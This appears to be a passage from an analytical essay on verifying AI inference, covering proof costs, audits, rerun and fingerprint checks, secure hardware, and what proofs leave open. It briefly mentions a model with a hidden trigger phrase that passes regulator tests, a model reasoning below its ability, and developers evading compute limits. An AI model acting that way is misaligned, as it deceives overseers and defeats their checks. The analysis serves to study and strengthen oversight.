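At an H100's rated power of 700 watts, even the smallest of these proving fleets would draw about 17 megawatts, compared with 0.7 megawatts for the serving fleet.

Better provers would reduce these numbers, but only to a limit, because a prover normally has to run the model again over the finished text. Inference engines process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text, so this second run alone adds 20 to 33% to the cost of generating a long reply.

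A provider with a billion requests a day would also produce 19 petabytes of FlashProve proofs daily. It would use up a commitment to its weights about every 24 minutes, and each new commitment takes 39 minutes to make. Two GPUs could make commitments fast enough, but the provider would also have to convince its customers that every new one covers the same weights, which the customers cannot see.

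The cost per request looks more manageable. A batched FlashProve proof takes 9.3 GPU-seconds per 1,024-token request, which costs 0.65 cents at the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg assumes for a different card. Willison (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so a request with 512 tokens of each would sell for 0.07 cents.

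| Request, half prompt and half reply | GPU cost of the proof | Price at Luna's rates | Proof cost divided by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's looser mode | 0.65 cents | 0.07 cents | 9 |
| 1,024 tokens, FlashProve with one proof for every token | $3.31 | 0.07 cents | 4,600 |
| 4,096 tokens, Sable, four texts proved together | 4.4 cents | 0.29 cents | 15 |
| 16,384 tokens, Sable | 28 cents | 1.15 cents | 24 |

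Luna is not one of the models that FlashProve or Sable proves, and OpenAI does not publish its size, so the last column gives only an order of magnitude. The ratios are lower than the overheads because a price covers idle hardware, staff and profit as well as GPU time. A provider with thin margins would have a higher ratio.

### Why one company would not go first

If only one provider proved every reply in FlashProve's looser mode, it would have to charge about 0.72 cents for a request that its competitors sell for 0.07 cents. Some customers would pay ten times as much for a proof, but most would probably leave. The provider would also need GPUs for proving, while its competitors could use theirs to train their next models. A company that wants to offer proofs therefore has a good reason to wait until its competitors have to offer them too.

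Requiring proofs from all providers would remove most of this disadvantage, since the same request would cost about 0.65 cents more everywhere. But it would not make the proofs cheaper. If the number of GPUs stayed fixed and each serving GPU needed 24 to 47 others to prove its work, the industry could answer only 2 to 4% as many requests as before, regardless of what the proofs established.

The rule would also favour small models and short answers, because proving time grows with the number of active parameters and tokens. If a model wrote 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a one-line answer, the provider would have to prove the computation behind all of them. Customers could avoid the extra cost by running an open model themselves or buying from a provider in a country without the rule.

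Countries would face the same problem as companies. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) notes that each side of an agreement to restrict AI would have an incentive to cheat. A common rule therefore protects honest developers only if someone can detect when others break it.

The competitive argument is much weaker if providers don't have to prove everything. One option is to prove only high-stakes replies. A proof that costs 0.65 cents is a minor expense for a bank that uses the reply to decide on a loan. If one reply in 1,000 needs a proof, an overhead of 47 adds 4.7% to the total cost of serving, and the provider can charge this to the customers who want the proofs. As in a random audit, customers should ask for the proof only after they receive the reply, so that the provider can't use a cheaper model for replies it knows it won't have to prove.

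Proving later also lets customers get answers without waiting for the proof, and the provider can use GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. If customers keep a fleet busy 70% of the time, the idle 30% would be enough to prove 0.9 to 1.8% of all replies at an overhead of 24 to 47 times. However, a developer could use those idle hours for research instead. A late proof also cannot stop a customer from acting on a wrong answer, although it can establish who was responsible.

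The idle hours would cover a random audit of 0.05% of replies many times over. The proofs would then add about 4.5% to the cost of serving, and running Solberg's integer engine would add 27%. A provider that adopted audits alone would therefore have costs about a third higher than its competitors', instead of ten times as high.

### Cheaper ways to check a model

An auditor who has the weights does not need a proof, because they can run the model over the prompt and reply together and check whether it would have produced the same text. FlashProve uses this kind of run as the baseline for its overhead, so a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the rerun. Rerunning a 1,024-token request would cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

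Checking a computation by rerunning it is difficult because two honest runs can give different results. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token. The provider can prevent this by using a deterministic engine, which performs every operation in a fixed order no matter how many other requests it is handling. An auditor with the same software and type of GPU can then require an exact match. In the training experiments by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, exact repeatability added 1.6 to 8.2% overhead, but the figure for inference may differ.

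Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates small rounding differences. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose "large" and "big" have scores of 5.0 and 4.6, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the engine outputs "big". An auditor who knows the seed of the random numbers can repeat this calculation. If the reply contains "large" instead, the auditor finds that its total is 0.3 below the highest. A gap of 0.01 could be a rounding difference, but larger gaps in many places suggest a different model.

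This method adds no work for the provider. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the correct one almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different types of GPU. Even with a 2% mismatch rate, a provider could change ten tokens in a 500-token reply without raising suspicion, though it would typically have only two or three tokens to choose from in each place. A proof based on an integer model allows no such differences.

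Other methods compare values from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of these values with each reply, and the auditor reruns the model and compares the results. Such fingerprints take 5 to 20 bytes per token, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The published version of *TOPLOC* reports that the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models missed small changes, such as a lower-precision version of the weights. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected a 4-bit version of the weights from two tokens.

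A fingerprint of this kind doesn't show that the expected model wrote the text. A provider can write a reply with a cheap model, run the expected model over the finished text and send a valid fingerprint. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much to run as the expected one, the two steps together cost 30 to 43% as much as honest service, because a model reads text much faster than it generates it. Token-DiFR would detect this, since the expected model would have chosen different tokens. A cryptographic proof has the same weakness unless it also covers the choice of tokens, as Sable's does.

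Some methods let the verifier check an output without rerunning the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the provider commits to the values inside the model and later opens the layers that matter most to the output. For a LLaMA-2 model, this adds 0.97% to the provider's time, and the verifier's check takes 0.12% of the time of an ordinary run. But the guarantee is only statistical. The cryptography shows that the provider did not change the values after committing to them, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish where the values came from.

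A customer can also split the work between two companies. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which two servers run an open model for a client without learning the client's question. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes. For Llama-2-70B, the client needs 179 megabytes of storage instead of the 140 gigabytes the model takes up. The servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires. The protocol depends on the two companies not colluding.

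Secure hardware instead uses a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer, measures the software it loads and signs the result. The client checks the signature in almost no time. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that companies already use such systems in production, so the overhead is evidently acceptable.

| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the verifier | What the verifier needs or has to trust |
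|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Probably a few percent | One run over the finished text | The weights, the prompt, and the same software and GPU type |
| Token-DiFR | None | One run over the finished text | The weights, the prompt and the random seed |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | A few bytes per token | One run over the finished text | The weights, the prompt, and the provider's word that the model wrote the text |
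| TensorCommitments | 0.97% | 0.12% of an ordinary run | A public model, a trusted setup and a good choice of layers |
| Secure hardware | Low enough for production | Checking a signature | The manufacturer's keys, firmware and physical protection |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the run over the finished text | 17 to 21 seconds on a processor | The commitment and the proof software |

The case for fingerprints and reruns is strong for open models, because anyone can download the weights. Karvonen and colleagues have already checked several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They asked for the most likely token each time, which makes the random seed unnecessary. A proof would cost far more and would mainly help customers who have no GPU and don't trust anyone else to do the check.

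The verifier of a closed model doesn't have the weights and often doesn't have the hidden instructions the provider adds to each prompt. The developer could give them to an auditor, but the auditor might leak them, and everyone else would have to trust the auditor. A government might accept this arrangement with a company in its own country, but rival governments seem very unlikely to give each other their best models.

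Supporters of secure hardware can reply that it keeps the weights secret at a small fraction of the cost of a proof. Song objects that it shifts trust to the manufacturer, whose keys and firmware must be sound, and that it works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. The second objection may be out of date, because noze describes a secure platform for Google's chips. But Google designs those chips, runs the service and checks the measurements against its own internal reference values, so an outsider still has to trust Google at every step. In an agreement between rival countries, one side may well have designed the other's chips.

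Anyone can check a cryptographic proof without access to the weights or trust in a chip manufacturer. These advantages are the reason to accept the extra factor of 72 to 94. The overhead is worthwhile when the two sides have no auditor or chip maker they both trust, and when proving only a random sample keeps the total cost low. They would still have to trust the proof software. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified, but a correct verifier rejects false proofs however they were made, which limits the risk.

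### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a particular model gave a particular answer. If a customer asks for the year of a court ruling and the model gets it wrong, the proof is still valid. It is also valid if the error comes from outside information the model relied on. Song explicitly states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of results from external tools, such as a web search.

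A provider can also influence an answer without breaking the rules the proof covers. If it contributes to the random seed, it can generate several replies and send the one it likes best. Song does not try to prevent this, or to stop the model itself from reasoning less than it could. Song's security statement says that the provider must hold a record of a computation that follows the rules, but it does not cover which machine did the work.

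A proof does not show that a model is safe. The commitment fixes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, but does not describe that behaviour. If a model passed a regulator's tests but behaved dangerously when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, proofs would confirm that every customer was using the approved model without revealing the flaw. A commitment to a large number of hidden weights also does not show that they are all useful, since many could be zeros or copies of one another.

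The main gap in using proofs to enforce limits on AI development is that a developer can run computation without proving it. Regulators would like to use proofs of inference as evidence that chips are not training a new model. Suppose they know that a developer has 1,000 GPUs and believe that each can process 8,000 tokens per second. The developer proves that it processed 622 billion tokens in a day, which is 90% of the fleet's apparent capacity and seems to leave only 10% of the day for anything else. But if the developer has secretly doubled its software's speed, that work took only 45% of the day, and the GPUs were free for the other 55%.

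The developer may also have chips that the regulator doesn't know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore wants companies to report how they divide all their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Proofs could support parts of such a report but could not show that it was complete.

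If a developer hid 5,000 of its 100,000 GPUs, a training run that takes 90 days on all of them would take about five years on the hidden ones, assuming the time grew in proportion. Inspectors who found the other 95% would therefore slow the run twentyfold, provided that proofs or other checks kept the developer from training on those chips.

Even with complete records of inference, developers might be able to do more research than the regulator intended, because an approved model can write code for its successor or generate its training data. Lui warns against relying mainly on checks that monitored chips run only permitted models (*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, 2026). The alternative is to check the training itself, for example against a limit on the number of operations. Lui considers this technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue under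 an agreement.

The tools may be least reliable where governments would need them most. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how companies run AI models. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to evade it. David (in Somerville) says the technical tools for an international agreement are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

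### Certificates for the answer itself

For some tasks, the answer can serve as a certificate of its own correctness, so it doesn't matter which model produced it. If a model says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, one multiplication verifies this. Freivalds' check similarly verifies a matrix product. The most powerful certificates of this kind are formal mathematical proofs, which a program such as Lean can check line by line.

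Formal proofs are becoming much easier to produce. In 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took a year. Mathematicians expected the translation into Lean to take years. Dozens of AI agents finished it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

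The agents generated about six billion output tokens, which would cost $7,200 at Luna's price. The true cost was probably much higher, because the agents used a more capable model and the figure leaves out the large amount of text they had to read. Smaller results take far fewer resources. Anthropic's researchers formalized another well-known theorem, on writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days with three personal subscriptions.

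Execution proofs for the same six billion tokens would show which model wrote the 13 million lines, but not that the theorem was true. The Lean proof establishes that without any information about the model. If FlashProve could handle the agents' long texts and each proof covered 512 new tokens, a model the size of Maverick would need about 11.7 million proofs, which would take about three and a half years of GPU time and cost about $76,000.

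A Lean proof certifies only a formal statement, so someone has to check that it is the statement people care about. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof contains no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Proving that an answer is correct is much harder outside mathematics. A programmer can state formally that a function sorts a list, and a model can prove that its code does so, but nobody can write such a statement for a good summary, a sound medical diagnosis or a fair assessment of a job applicant. Forecasts can be checked only after the event. For tasks like these, an execution proof may be the strongest cryptographic evidence available, even though it doesn't show whether the answer is any good.

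If a model finds a vulnerability during a security review, it can usually demonstrate the attack, and anyone can test it. If it finds none, there is usually no short proof that the code is safe. An execution proof could at least show that a specific model examined a specific version of the code and reported no problems. The customer would also want to know how many times the developer ran the review, since the developer could repeat it with different instructions until the model found nothing and publish only that result.
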